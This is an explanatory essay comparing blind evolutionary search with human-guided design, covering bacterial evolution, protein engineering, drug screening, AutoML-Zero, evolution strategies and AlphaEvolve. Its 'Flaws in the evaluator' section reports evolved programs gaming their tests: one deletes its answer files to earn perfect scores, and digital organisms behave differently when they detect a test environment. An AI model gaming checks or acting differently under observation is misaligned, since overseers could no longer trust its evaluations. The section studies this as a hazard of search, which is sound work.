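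Minnich and Hovde (2025) continue the disagreement in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, pointing out that no other population in Lenski's experiment has evolved the ability to use citrate in the 20 years since.

Three billion starting cells are about four orders of magnitude fewer than 28 trillion divisions, although some of those cells must also have divided during the wait. Thinking replaced trials here because the researchers knew which trait they wanted and designed an evaluator for it. But they also knew that the trait was possible and which gene it probably involved, whereas Lenski's group wasn't looking for it at all.

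The original experiment is still running. It moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022, and Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that it restarted at Michigan State on 10 September 2025 at 82,000 generations. By late November the laboratory had frozen samples from generation 82,500. Even a search without foresight takes a lot of routine work. Barrick counts more than 12,000 daily transfers, over a third of them done by one laboratory manager, Neerja Hajela.

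The experiment has covered only a very short stretch of evolution. Van Hofwegen and colleagues equate 63,000 generations of bacteria with a little over a million years of human evolution, a tiny fraction of the time animals have had nervous systems. In the experiment's best-known result, the cells reused a transporter they already had. That result is therefore better evidence of how blind search rearranges working parts than of how it makes new ones.

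### How common are working proteins?

To find out how often new parts arise from scratch, biologists have to start from random sequences. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made about six trillion proteins, each a chain of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind to ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy.

Six trillion proteins are too many to test one at a time, so Keefe and Szostak used mRNA display, which attaches each protein to the messenger RNA that encodes it. Messenger RNA is a working copy of a gene, and cells use it as the instructions for building a protein. *High throughput sequencing of in vitro selections of mRNA-displayed peptides* explains how researchers attach a small molecule called puromycin to the end of each RNA. The protein-building machinery adds puromycin to the chain as if it were the next building block,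 which links the protein to its RNA. The researchers can then keep the proteins that stick to ATP, copy the RNA attached to them, use those copies to make a new batch with a larger share of ATP-binding proteins, and repeat.

The process yielded four ATP-binding proteins that did not resemble each other or any known natural protein. Four in six trillion is one in 1.5 trillion, but the true frequency is probably higher, because some working proteins were presumably lost in the early rounds, when there were very few copies of each. ASBMB Today quotes Szostak's estimate of about one in 10^11. The frequency may be lower for proteins without attached RNA, because the RNA seems to have helped the proteins from the first eight rounds bind.

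There are about 10^104 possible chains of 80 amino acids, so the library sampled only a tiny fraction of them. But if one chain in 10^11 binds ATP, about 10^93 chains do, and a blind search can succeed by finding any of them.

The result doesn't apply to every function. *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning* (2025) gives a range for the frequency of functional proteins from one in 10^11 to one in 10^77. Much of that range probably depends on what counts as functional, since binding to a common molecule is far easier than speeding up a particular reaction. The difference matters for early life. Earlier we allowed bacteria 5 × 10^44 random attempts at a gene. They would have succeeded about 5 × 10^33 times if one attempt in 10^11 worked, but if only one in 10^77 did, they would have been 32 orders of magnitude short of a single success, unless they could start from something that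 already partly worked.

### Directed evolution

Protein engineers nearly always start from an existing protein that partly works. In directed evolution, they make many mutated versions of it, test them, and use the best as the parent of the next round. Frances Arnold, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the method for enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak, 2026) notes that the method works even when nobody understands in detail how the protein does its job.

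Keefe and Szostak could run trillions of trials because they selected for binding, which lets researchers pull the good candidates out of an enormous mixture all at once. Enzyme engineers can't run that many because they usually have to measure how much product each variant makes, while keeping track of which variant made it.

*Protein-confined imidazolium intermediates enable diverse biocatalytic C–C and C–N bond formations* (2026) describes a conventional campaign. The researchers began with an enzyme that already carried out the reaction they wanted and put it through three rounds of evolution. In each round they chose 20 to 24 positions in the protein and randomised them one at a time. They grew the variants in 96-well plates and estimated the activity of each from how its mixture absorbed light. They then retested the most active 1% or so with a slower, more accurate method and combined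 the useful mutations by shuffling pieces of DNA. In all, they tested more than 4,000 clones. The final enzyme had five mutations and converted 2.4 times as much material under the test conditions.

The mutations at each position were random, but people chose almost everything else: the starting enzyme, the positions to vary, the number of changes per variant, both tests, the cut-off and when to stop. These choices kept the search space small enough for a few thousand trials. Randomising just ten positions at once would have allowed 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible variants.

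### Letting a model choose the variants

Arnold's laboratory has also used machine learning to choose which variants to test. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) wanted an enzyme for a reaction that doesn't occur in nature. The reaction makes a ring of three carbon atoms and gives a mixture of two forms of the product, *cis* and *trans*, of which they wanted *cis*. Their starting enzyme came from a microbe's oxygen-binding protein and gave a total yield of about 40%, but the yield of *cis* was only 12%.

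The researchers chose five positions near where the reaction happens, because earlier work suggested that mutations there affect one another. Conventional methods did badly. No single mutation at these positions improved the enzyme significantly, and combining the most promising ones didn't produce a good enzyme either. An engineer who kept only individual improvements would have had little idea what to try next.

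Five positions with 20 possible amino acids each give 3.2 million combinations. The campaign then went as follows:

1. Yang and colleagues mutated all five positions at random, picked 384 samples and obtained measurements for 216 distinct variants. A few made much more of the *cis* product than anything they had tested before.
2. They trained five small neural networks on these results and used them to choose 90 new variants. The best gave a total yield of 93%, with 12 parts *cis* to one part *trans*.
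3. They retrained the networks on the new results and chose another 90. The best gave a total yield of 99% and a ratio of 14 to one, which is about 93% *cis*.

The researchers tested 396 variants, about 0.01% of the possible ones. None of the five mutations in the final enzyme had looked obviously useful on its own.

We can use the second step to estimate how many trials the model saved. Nearly a third of the 90 variants it chose beat the best of the 216 random ones. Another random variant would have had a 1 in 217 chance of doing so, which means 90 more would have produced 0.4 such improvements on average. The model's choices produced nearly 30, so each was about 70 times as likely to be an improvement as a random variant. Finding 30 by random sampling would have taken around 6,500 tests.

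That compares the model with random sampling, which is a weaker baseline than conventional directed evolution. Yang and colleagues estimate that a conventional search would have needed around five rounds, with more screening in the later ones, but they didn't run one. They admit they can't prove their method was better without trying every possible order of mutations. Their 396 variants also can't be fairly compared with the 4,000 clones of the conventional campaign, because the enzymes, reactions and goals were different.

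Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search more closely in simulations, using other researchers' measurements of nearly all 160,000 combinations of amino acids at four positions in each of two proteins, GB1 and TrpB. The model-guided searches usually ended with better proteins than the average conventional search. But they also tested more variants, 480 each, whereas trying all 19 alternatives at each of the four positions in turn takes only 76 tests. A real laboratory would need more than 76 samples, because random mutation produces some variants repeatedly and misses others. Even so, the simulations mainly show that the model helps the search avoid dead ends, and they provide much less evidence about how many trials it saves.

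*Bioengineering hybrid artificial life* (2025) describes another study of the same two proteins, which tried to improve directed evolution without sequencing the variants. The study's method raised the chance of reaching the best possible protein by up to 19 times for GB1 and 7 times for TrpB. If a laboratory could repeat a search until it succeeded, and the chance of success was low to begin with, the number of attempts needed would fall by up to the same factors. These are the best cases, so a typical saving would be smaller.

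Engineers have to plan for models' mistakes. In *Enhanced Sequence-Activity Mapping and Evolution of Artificial Metalloenzymes by Active Learning* (2024), researchers used a model to design 720 variants of an enzyme that carries an artificial metal catalyst. They left out some of its top predictions to keep the set varied, in case those predictions were all wrong in the same way. Yang and colleagues found that general methods for predicting which mutations a protein will tolerate were little help with their reaction, probably because natural proteins had never evolved to perform it, so their own model first had to learn from the 216 random trials.

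So better choices can reduce the number of trials by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred on a problem of this kind. But the problem was narrow, because the engineers had a working enzyme and a single measurable goal, and they knew from previous research which five positions to vary. Yang and colleagues call the choice of positions an open challenge, and they don't know how quickly the number of trials would grow with more positions.

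### When the test is poor

In that campaign, the evaluator measured almost exactly what the engineers wanted. The best variants from the plates also did well when the team retested them in separate vials. Drug companies have a harder job because they need to know whether a molecule will help patients, but can't test a million candidate molecules on patients. They screen them on isolated proteins, cells and animals instead.

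*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why drug discovery became much more expensive while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. Screening and DNA sequencing also became far cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted research cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

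Their model gives each candidate two numbers. *Y* is its score on the screening test and *R* is how well it would really do in patients. Both follow a bell curve across all candidates, and the correlation between them measures how good the test is. A correlation of 1 means that the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means that it tells the company nothing. The company keeps every candidate whose score reaches a threshold *y*, and a drug works if its real performance reaches a threshold *r*. The share of the kept candidates that work is

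P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

Screening more candidates helps because it lets the company set a higher threshold. If the company screens 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps, it can require a score 3.09 standard deviations above average.

Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work. The table gives the share of kept candidates that work, calculated from Scannell and Bosley's formula.

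| Correlation between test and outcome | 1,000 screened per candidate kept | 10,000 screened | 100,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

A company whose test has a correlation of 0.4, and which screens 1,000 candidates for each one it keeps, will be right 14% of the time. Screening ten times as many candidates raises this to 21%, while a slightly better test, with a correlation of 0.5, raises it to 23% with no extra screening. The difference is greater for a very poor test, where raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.3 helps more than screening a hundred times as many candidates.

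Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 small or be unable to detect it. Companies rarely find out how well a test predicts results in patients, because candidates that fail the test are never given to patients. A tenfold increase in screening, by contrast, is obvious to everyone.

Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of their examples, one candidate in ten would work and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one working drug for every 14 candidates screened. Two tests in a row with correlations of 0.7 need 33 candidates, and three with correlations of 0.6 need 70. A second test can make the final choice worse if its results correlate closely with the first test's but hardly at all with outcomes in patients.

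The advantage of a better test varies. When the test is already good and working drugs are extremely rare, more screening helps a lot. The model also assumes bell curves, although Scannell and Bosley found that other distributions often gave similar results. The model doesn't establish what went wrong in the drug industry. They hypothesize that where a test predicts well, companies soon find good drugs, and research moves on to diseases whose tests are worse. Higher standards for new drugs may also have contributed, since in the model they would make successes rarer too.

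The model also leaves out the danger that cumulative selection may exploit flaws in its evaluator, as evolution on computers has often done. Even without that danger, AI researchers face a version of the drug companies' problem when they test ideas on small models, because some of the gains don't carry over to large ones. If the correlation between small-scale and large-scale results is low, running ten times as many small experiments may help less than finding a slightly better way to predict which results will hold at large scale.

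## Evolution run on computers

A computer can keep a complete record of an evolving population, including every ancestor, which biologists can't do with bacteria. It can also rerun the population's evolution under different rules. Computer scientists have used evolving programs to test how much blind search can achieve, and engineers have tried to put it to practical use.

### Digital organisms

Richard Lenski, who founded the twelve populations of bacteria, also worked with organisms made of software. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a system in which each organism is a short program that copies itself. Copying introduces random errors, and each new organism overwrites a neighbour or its own parent. Organisms compete for processor time, so a program that gets more of it leaves more copies.

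The ancestor had 50 instructions, drawn from a language of 26. It needed 15 of them to copy itself, and the rest were blank filler. Organisms could earn extra processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on numbers they read in. The two easiest doubled an organism's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. It requires at least five uses of the language's only logic instruction, plus other instructions to move the numbers around. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions.

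When simpler functions also earned rewards, 23 of 50 populations of 3,600 organisms each evolved EQU. When only EQU earned a reward, none of another 50 populations evolved it, although they tested more distinct programs (about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million). That is over a billion programs without a success, compared with one success for about every 27 million programs when simpler functions were rewarded.

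This is the same puzzle as the 100-bit string, but the designers of this system had not built the answer into the scoring bit by bit. No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues tried 36 sets of rules that each left one or two simpler functions unrewarded, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, a slightly lower proportion than before. So the experimenters didn't need to know the path to EQU, but they did need to reward enough simpler functions along the way.

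The path to EQU was also indirect. In one population, EQU appeared 111 mutational steps after the ancestor. Eighteen of those steps were harmful, and two of them cut fitness by more than half. One of these destroyed the ability to perform a simple function, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. A blind search can therefore get past a harmful mutation if a useful one follows before the damaged lineage dies out.

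Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had unfairly favored their result by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer for biology, but for AI it leaves open who supplies the intermediate rewards. In nature the environment supplied them, but in Avida people chose nine functions that build on one another and set the reward for each by its difficulty.

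### Evolving a learning algorithm

Google researchers later tried the approach on machine learning itself. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a search could discover a complete learning algorithm from basic mathematics. Each candidate was a program with three parts. Setup prepared the memory, Predict produced an answer for an example, and Learn adjusted the memory using the right answer. The programs could use 65 operations, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out calculus, so a program could use gradients only if the search found a way to compute them.

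Every program in the main experiment started empty. The search then repeated a simple cycle:

1. Delete the oldest program in the population.
2. Pick ten programs at random and choose the best of them as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and usually mutate the copy, by adding or removing an instruction, changing one of an instruction's arguments, or replacing every instruction in one of the three parts.
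4. Train and test the new program on small tasks, such as telling two kinds of object apart in shrunken photographs, and record its score.

Each processor core got through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, 10,000 cores would get through about 10^13 programs in five days, although the system identified many as duplicates and abandoned many poor ones early.

In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat a simple neural network that people had designed. The best one scored 84.1% on a final test with full-sized images, against 82.2% for the network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It contained several techniques that researchers already used, including normalised gradients and a form of averaging the weights from different stages of training. Other runs adapted to the amount of training data. With only 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a way of adding noise that helps a network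 avoid memorising its data, while none of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

The project is best known for rediscovering backpropagation, the standard method of computing a network's gradients, but the search had much more help in that experiment than in the main one. Real and colleagues generated the data with a neural network of the kind they hoped to find, allowed only the operations that such a network needs, and fixed the length of each part of the program. The main experiment removed these restrictions, and its best program still computed a correct gradient for its own, different design.

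Selection made searching this space much more efficient, especially when good programs were rare. In a restricted version of the easiest task, fitting a straight-line relationship, about one random program in ten million was good enough, and evolution found good programs five times as efficiently as random search. Its advantage was larger on tasks where good programs were rarer, and random search found no good programs for data from a neural network.

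But human ideas about how to run the search mattered too. In a smaller set of tests, Real and colleagues added improvements to the method one at a time and ran each version on 1,000 processes for five days. The table shows how many runs found a program better than a plain neural network.

| Version of the search | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Basic evolution | 0 |
| Processes also exchange programs | 0 |
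| Also recognises duplicate programs | 4 |
| Also uses a second set of images | 8 |
| Also stops testing poor programs early | 16 |

Human thought about the problem raised the success rate from zero to about half, with the same machines running for the same five days. More compute might have had the same effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much more would have been needed.

People also had to do a lot of work afterwards. Some programs calculated the size of each learning step from a quantity that happened to have the right value on the small tasks. Performance could collapse on larger images because that value was wrong for them. Somebody had to read the code, find the line responsible and replace it with a constant that could be tuned.

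Several of the same researchers used a related method in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) to look for a better optimiser, the rule that updates a network's parameters during training. They started the search from AdamW, a standard optimiser designed by people, rather than from nothing as before, and simplified the winning program by hand. The earlier search had rediscovered old techniques, but this one produced a new optimiser, Lion, that engineers could use. In one kind of image training, Lion matched the usual method with as little as a fifth of the computation, though later comparisons with carefully tuned versions of AdamW found much smaller gains.

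### What random search says about the search space

Most automated design of neural networks used much narrower search spaces than AutoML-Zero. In architecture search, a program chooses how to connect a network's layers, and ordinary gradient training then sets the parameters. In 2017 Real and other colleagues evolved image classifiers from very simple starting networks and reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Two years later, evolved networks called AmoebaNets slightly outperformed the best hand-designed ones on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark.

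The AmoebaNet search, one of these apparent successes for evolution, only had to arrange the inside of a small module. It chose from layers that experts had already developed for images, and people had fixed how copies of the module stacked to make a full network.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how well random search does in such spaces. They picked architectures at random and, to save compute, scored them using one set of trained parameters shared by all the candidates. On CIFAR-10, the networks they found had an average error of about 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, a leading search method. On a standard language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS. Real and colleagues cite this and other comparisons which found that advanced methods often beat random search only marginally.

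A strong random baseline shows how common good designs are in the space being searched. If the best of 1,000 random candidates is about as good as anything an elaborate search finds, then roughly one candidate in 1,000 is that good. Suppose that good designs in a more general space are as rare as one in 10^12, the figure that Real and colleagues give for some easy tasks in their own search space. Then whoever narrowed the space made good designs a billion times as common. That is equivalent to answering 30 yes-or-no questions about the design correctly before the search began, which leaves only ten to be settled by the search.

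The numbers in that example come from different problems, so they only illustrate the reasoning. A baseline can also look strong because noisy scores hide the differences between methods, or because every design in the space performs about equally well. But the designs would be equally good because of how people chose the space. Either way, counting only the trials in the search would leave out most of the cognitive labour.

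That labour can greatly reduce the compute needed. Real and colleagues note that, within about two years, better search spaces cut the hardware for comparable architecture searches from hundreds of graphics processors to one. Removing human design has the opposite effect. Their own far more general search, which had no image layers to draw on, reached 84% accuracy at telling two categories apart, while the classifiers evolved in 2017 had reached 94.6% with ten categories. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how long each candidate trained, but the general search space couldn't express convolution, the central operation in most image networks of the time.

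*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* doesn't treat automated tuning as evidence for the evolutionary route to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that developers may well use an outer search to choose an algorithm's settings, but that people still design most of the inner algorithm and can understand it. Architecture search fits that description well, but AutoML-Zero fits it less well because its programs started empty and the researchers struggled to read the results.

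Pope objects in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that splitting a given amount of compute among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs would waste it, because the best known way to get a capable system is to train one large model. Developers can still use small models to tune their methods before they scale up. On this view, evolution had to search over brain designs because animals can't pass on through their genes what they have learned, and AI developers don't have this limitation.

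### Can anyone specify the right space?

Jennifer Lin's objection concerns this choice. She doubts that anyone can specify a space of brains as rich as evolution's. Her April 2022 essay, posted online as *a review of the bio anchors report*, later won a prize in a contest for criticism. According to the judges' summary, the space would have to contain something capable of general intelligence, and a program would have to be able to search it efficiently.

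The first requirement is easy to meet on its own, because the set of all computer programs contains a generally intelligent one if any such program is possible. The architecture searches show that the second is also easy to meet on its own. Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin's examples of features of the brain that a suitable space might have to include. The brain's signals run backwards as well as forwards in complicated loops, its state seems to change by more complicated rules than a neural network's, and its wiring changes during life.

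She suggested setting an upper bound on the computation needed by working out how long it would take to try every design in such a space. That bound would be far too high to be useful. There are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible Avida programs of the ancestor's length, yet populations often found EQU after testing some ten million. As with the 100-bit string, the length of the search depends mostly on whether partial solutions score better. This makes Lin's problem harder, because somebody would have to know both that the space contained general intelligence and that a path of improvements led to it.

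A commenter on the essay thought the disagreement came down to intuition about whether the brain relies on some special architecture outside the space of current algorithms, which an imitation of evolution would miss even with 10^44 FLOP. The commenter estimated that Lin considered this about 50% likely and Cotra 10%, and thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted the description and argued that as long as everyone can choose this probability freely, it may affect a forecast more than all the calculations about compute.

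The progress of language models since 2022 favours the lower numbers, because most of it has come from transformers, a family of networks introduced in 2017. But people designed the transformer and trained it with gradients. Its success makes it less likely that AI needs an undiscovered architecture, but is very weak evidence about whether a blind search could have found the transformer.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the prospects for AI, raised a related dilemma in online discussions. A full rerun of evolution would take a lot of compute, but a reduced version may leave out some of the dimensions along which evolution searched. He objects to calling evolution brute force, because it used many design ideas in the genome and in the relations between species. For example, competition between animals has a much richer structure than the games AI systems play against copies of themselves.

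One correspondent answered that evolution was very stupid compared with human designers, yet had produced general intelligence without any philosophy. The correspondent didn't expect large evolutionary simulations to be feasible soon, but thought that ordinary engineering could find other ways forward without deep new theories of mind. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people would eventually need far fewer resources than evolution had used, but thought they would first need insights that nobody had yet had.

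Another correspondent pointed out that learning methods had already produced complicated structures with disproportionately little understanding going into them, and saw no way to establish how much more powerful a learning method would have to be. Benson-Tilsen was sceptical about the examples. He suspected that a network trained on data only learns structures fairly close to that data, and that a game-playing system such as AlphaZero acquires very narrow knowledge. He didn't claim to know how far away general intelligence was, and thought confidence in either direction was unjustified.

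Avida gives a small example of his dilemma. The populations with no reward for simpler functions had shorter programs and faster generations, so they needed less computation per candidate, but they were useless for evolving EQU. Leaving out only one or two of the rewards did little damage. Some of the savings in computation that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for are probably harmless too, but finding out which ones takes either understanding or many failed reruns.

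### Scores against gradients in practice

Evolution can also adjust the parameters of a network whose design people have already fixed. Evolution strategies add random noise to all the parameters at once, score the altered network, and after many such trials move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. The theoretical limit on the number of steps is the number gradient training needs multiplied by the number of parameters, but evolution strategies have sometimes needed far fewer.

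Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its successes, usually with gradients. On Atari video games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much play as A3C, a leading gradient method, but each unit of play took only about a third as much computation because they didn't calculate gradients. With about the same total computation, evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

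Evolution strategies were also easy to run on many machines. Each machine could reproduce the random changes the others tried, so the machines only had to send each other their scores. On 1,440 processor cores, evolution strategies trained a simulated human figure to walk in ten minutes. They also gain more from parallel trials than the mutating string of 100 bits did, because they combine information from all the trials instead of keeping only the best one.

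*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that groups at Uber and the University of Freiburg got similar results on Atari. Games probably favour the method, though. A player often can't tell which of thousands of moves led to a win, so gradient methods also have to learn from a noisy score. When a network learns from labelled examples, gradients carry much better information, and the method compares less well.

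In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues adapted trained large language models to new tasks using only scores. Such a method had seemed unlikely to work on models with billions of parameters. It needed many more steps than gradient training but much less memory. On the same graphics processor, it could train a model with 30 billion parameters, while gradient training could handle one with 2.7 billion.

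In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of models with up to eight billion parameters, trying only about 30 random changes per step. On an arithmetic puzzle, their models did better than ones trained with standard reinforcement learning. A gradient step usually takes about three times as much computation as running the network on the same examples. By this rough measure, a step with 30 trials takes about ten times as much computation as a gradient step, far less than eight billion times as much. A full comparison would also have to count the number of steps and the text that the models generate in each.

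Later in 2025, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, by Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues, described a kind of random change that takes less computation. For large models and large numbers of trials, it made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies, so that a trial took only slightly longer than running the model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported that, with a comparable amount of compute, evolution strategies came close to a standard reinforcement learning method on mathematics and reasoning, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities.

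The search probably needs so little computation because it starts from a trained language model. Gradient training on human writing has already given the model most of the abilities it needs, so many different small changes can improve its score on a particular task. Sarkar and colleagues did train a small language model from scratch without gradients, but developers of large models still use gradients for initial training, which normally takes most of the computation.

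These results weaken one argument for giving the evolution anchor little weight, since a method that uses only scores isn't necessarily hopelessly slow. But they don't support the anchor's figure of 10^41 FLOP, because none of these searches had to discover a network's design.

### Flaws in the evaluator

The Freiburg group used evolution strategies on the Atari game Q\*bert and raised the score from a previous record of about 24,000 to nearly a million, because the program had found a bug in the game that gave it points indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They chose the most surprising from more than 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often these things happen, but it does show the extra work they create for the people running the search.

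One case involved GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. A scoring program ran each candidate and compared its output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but their code was clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted these files. The scoring program then had nothing to compare outputs with and gave every candidate full marks, so selection could no longer favor better repairs.

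Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how organisms adapt to high mutation rates and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant whose speed had increased. Copying speeds levelled off for a while and then began to rise again.

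Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they looked harmless in the test and sped up again outside it. He changed the test to use random numbers, like the main environment. The organisms then evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and half of its descendants could still benefit later. Ofria solved the problem by tracking the copying speed of whole lineages and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

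Lehman and colleagues report that fixing the evaluator eventually produced sensible results in many such cases. But each fix needed someone to notice that the results were too good, work out why, and design a better test. A larger search is more likely to need such a fix. Suppose one candidate in a billion exploits a flaw in the evaluator. A search of ten million candidates, about the size of one Avida run, has a 1% chance of trying it. A search of 10^13, about the size of an AutoML-Zero run, would try it some 10,000 times, and selection would favour it every time.

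If someone reran evolution to produce intelligence, candidates might pass the selection test without being intelligent. Natural selection didn't have this problem, because survival and reproduction weren't proxies for another goal. Selecting for intelligence directly, as Shulman and Bostrom proposed, requires a test that only intelligent candidates can pass, even among trillions.

### Does evolved software scale?

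In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reasoned that if evolution is such a powerful way to design things, programmers with fast computers should be able to use it in their work, but they don't. He reviewed the achievements of evolutionary computation and found no case in which it had produced nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. After considering several explanations, he concluded that the main obstacle was the amount of computation required.

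Most of his case still holds after the later searches that did not use language models. AutoML-Zero is probably the best counterexample, since its programs started empty and became working learning algorithms. But each program could have at most 87 instructions, and people supplied the three-part structure and the tests. Lion is useful, but the search that found it started from an existing optimiser. GenProg also starts from a program that somebody has written. Evolution strategies have adjusted networks with billions of parameters, but adjusting numbers within a fixed design is very different from evolving a long program in which every part has to fit the others.

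His evidence is weaker on why this happened. Avida's populations tested about ten million programs each, and AutoML-Zero tested perhaps a million times as many, still far fewer than the number of animals that have lived. Longer programs might appear with many more trials, or they might need a language in which random changes are more often useful, as they are in living things, or an evaluator that rewards smaller steps. We can't tell from the failures which of these is right, and the last two would require people to do more of the thinking.

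Researchers are also unlikely to settle the matter by running a much larger blind search, because since about 2023 those who want to evolve longer programs have increasingly used language models to write the variations, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. These variations aren't blind, since the models have been trained on a great deal of human code.

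## Search guided by language models

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, so nearly all of its changes were useless. A language model asked to improve the same program can suggest a better optimiser, because its training text includes papers and code in which people made that change. A much larger share of its suggestions work, so a search needs fewer of them, but each one takes much more computation than a random change.

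One proposal in a search guided by a language model takes roughly as much computation as two or three billion AutoML-Zero trials. An AutoML-Zero processor core tested about 5,000 programs a second, so each program took about two million FLOP if the core performed 10^10 FLOP/s. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found that one proposal uses an average of about 28,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Assuming the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a proposal would need about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. A few thousand proposals would then take about as much computation as AutoML-Zero's whole search of 10^13 programs, not counting the computation used to test the proposals and train the model.

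So fewer trials don't necessarily mean less computation. The computation buys better proposals, and those proposals draw on thinking that people have already done.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

By 2022 researchers were using language models to vary the programs in an evolutionary search. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied this method to unsolved mathematical problems. It evolved programs that built larger cap sets (collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line) than any previously known. It also found better rules for packing items into bins. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, a 2026 paper on open problems whose solutions a computer can check, credits FunSearch with one of the first results by a language model on an open problem.

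FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. Larger models gave no benefit. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with stronger models, according to Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025).

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes the evaluator. The system then repeats this loop:

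1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions, which may include equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually by quoting a passage of the parent's code and writing a replacement.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the new program through the evaluator, often starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
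5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which keeps a variety of good programs and not only the best one.

The white paper illustrates the third step with an image classifier. The language model suggests adding layers and replacing one standard optimiser with another, and explains that the new optimiser usually works better when the network is also trained with a penalty on large weights. A blind search would find that combination only by chance.

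For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution instead of programs that construct one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. The language model needed a lot of compute to propose a program, but that program could then search through millions of candidates with little compute.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes in all. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

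Many of the improvements were small. One problem is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the record by 0.07%, from 2.6340 to 2.6358. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who has reviewed both systems, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen for AlphaEvolve, not including matrix multiplication.

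### Taking the system apart

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see how much worse it does. They tested on matrix multiplication and the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch one central sphere in a given number of dimensions. One version removed evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. Another left out the detailed context in the prompt. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the white paper, describes three more. Results were worse when the system used only small models or could change just one function. Progress was slower when it could not evolve the instructions in its own prompts.

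Every part helped, including cumulative selection. But two problems are too few to estimate how much each part contributes in general, and we can't work out from a lower score how many extra trials would have made up for the missing part.

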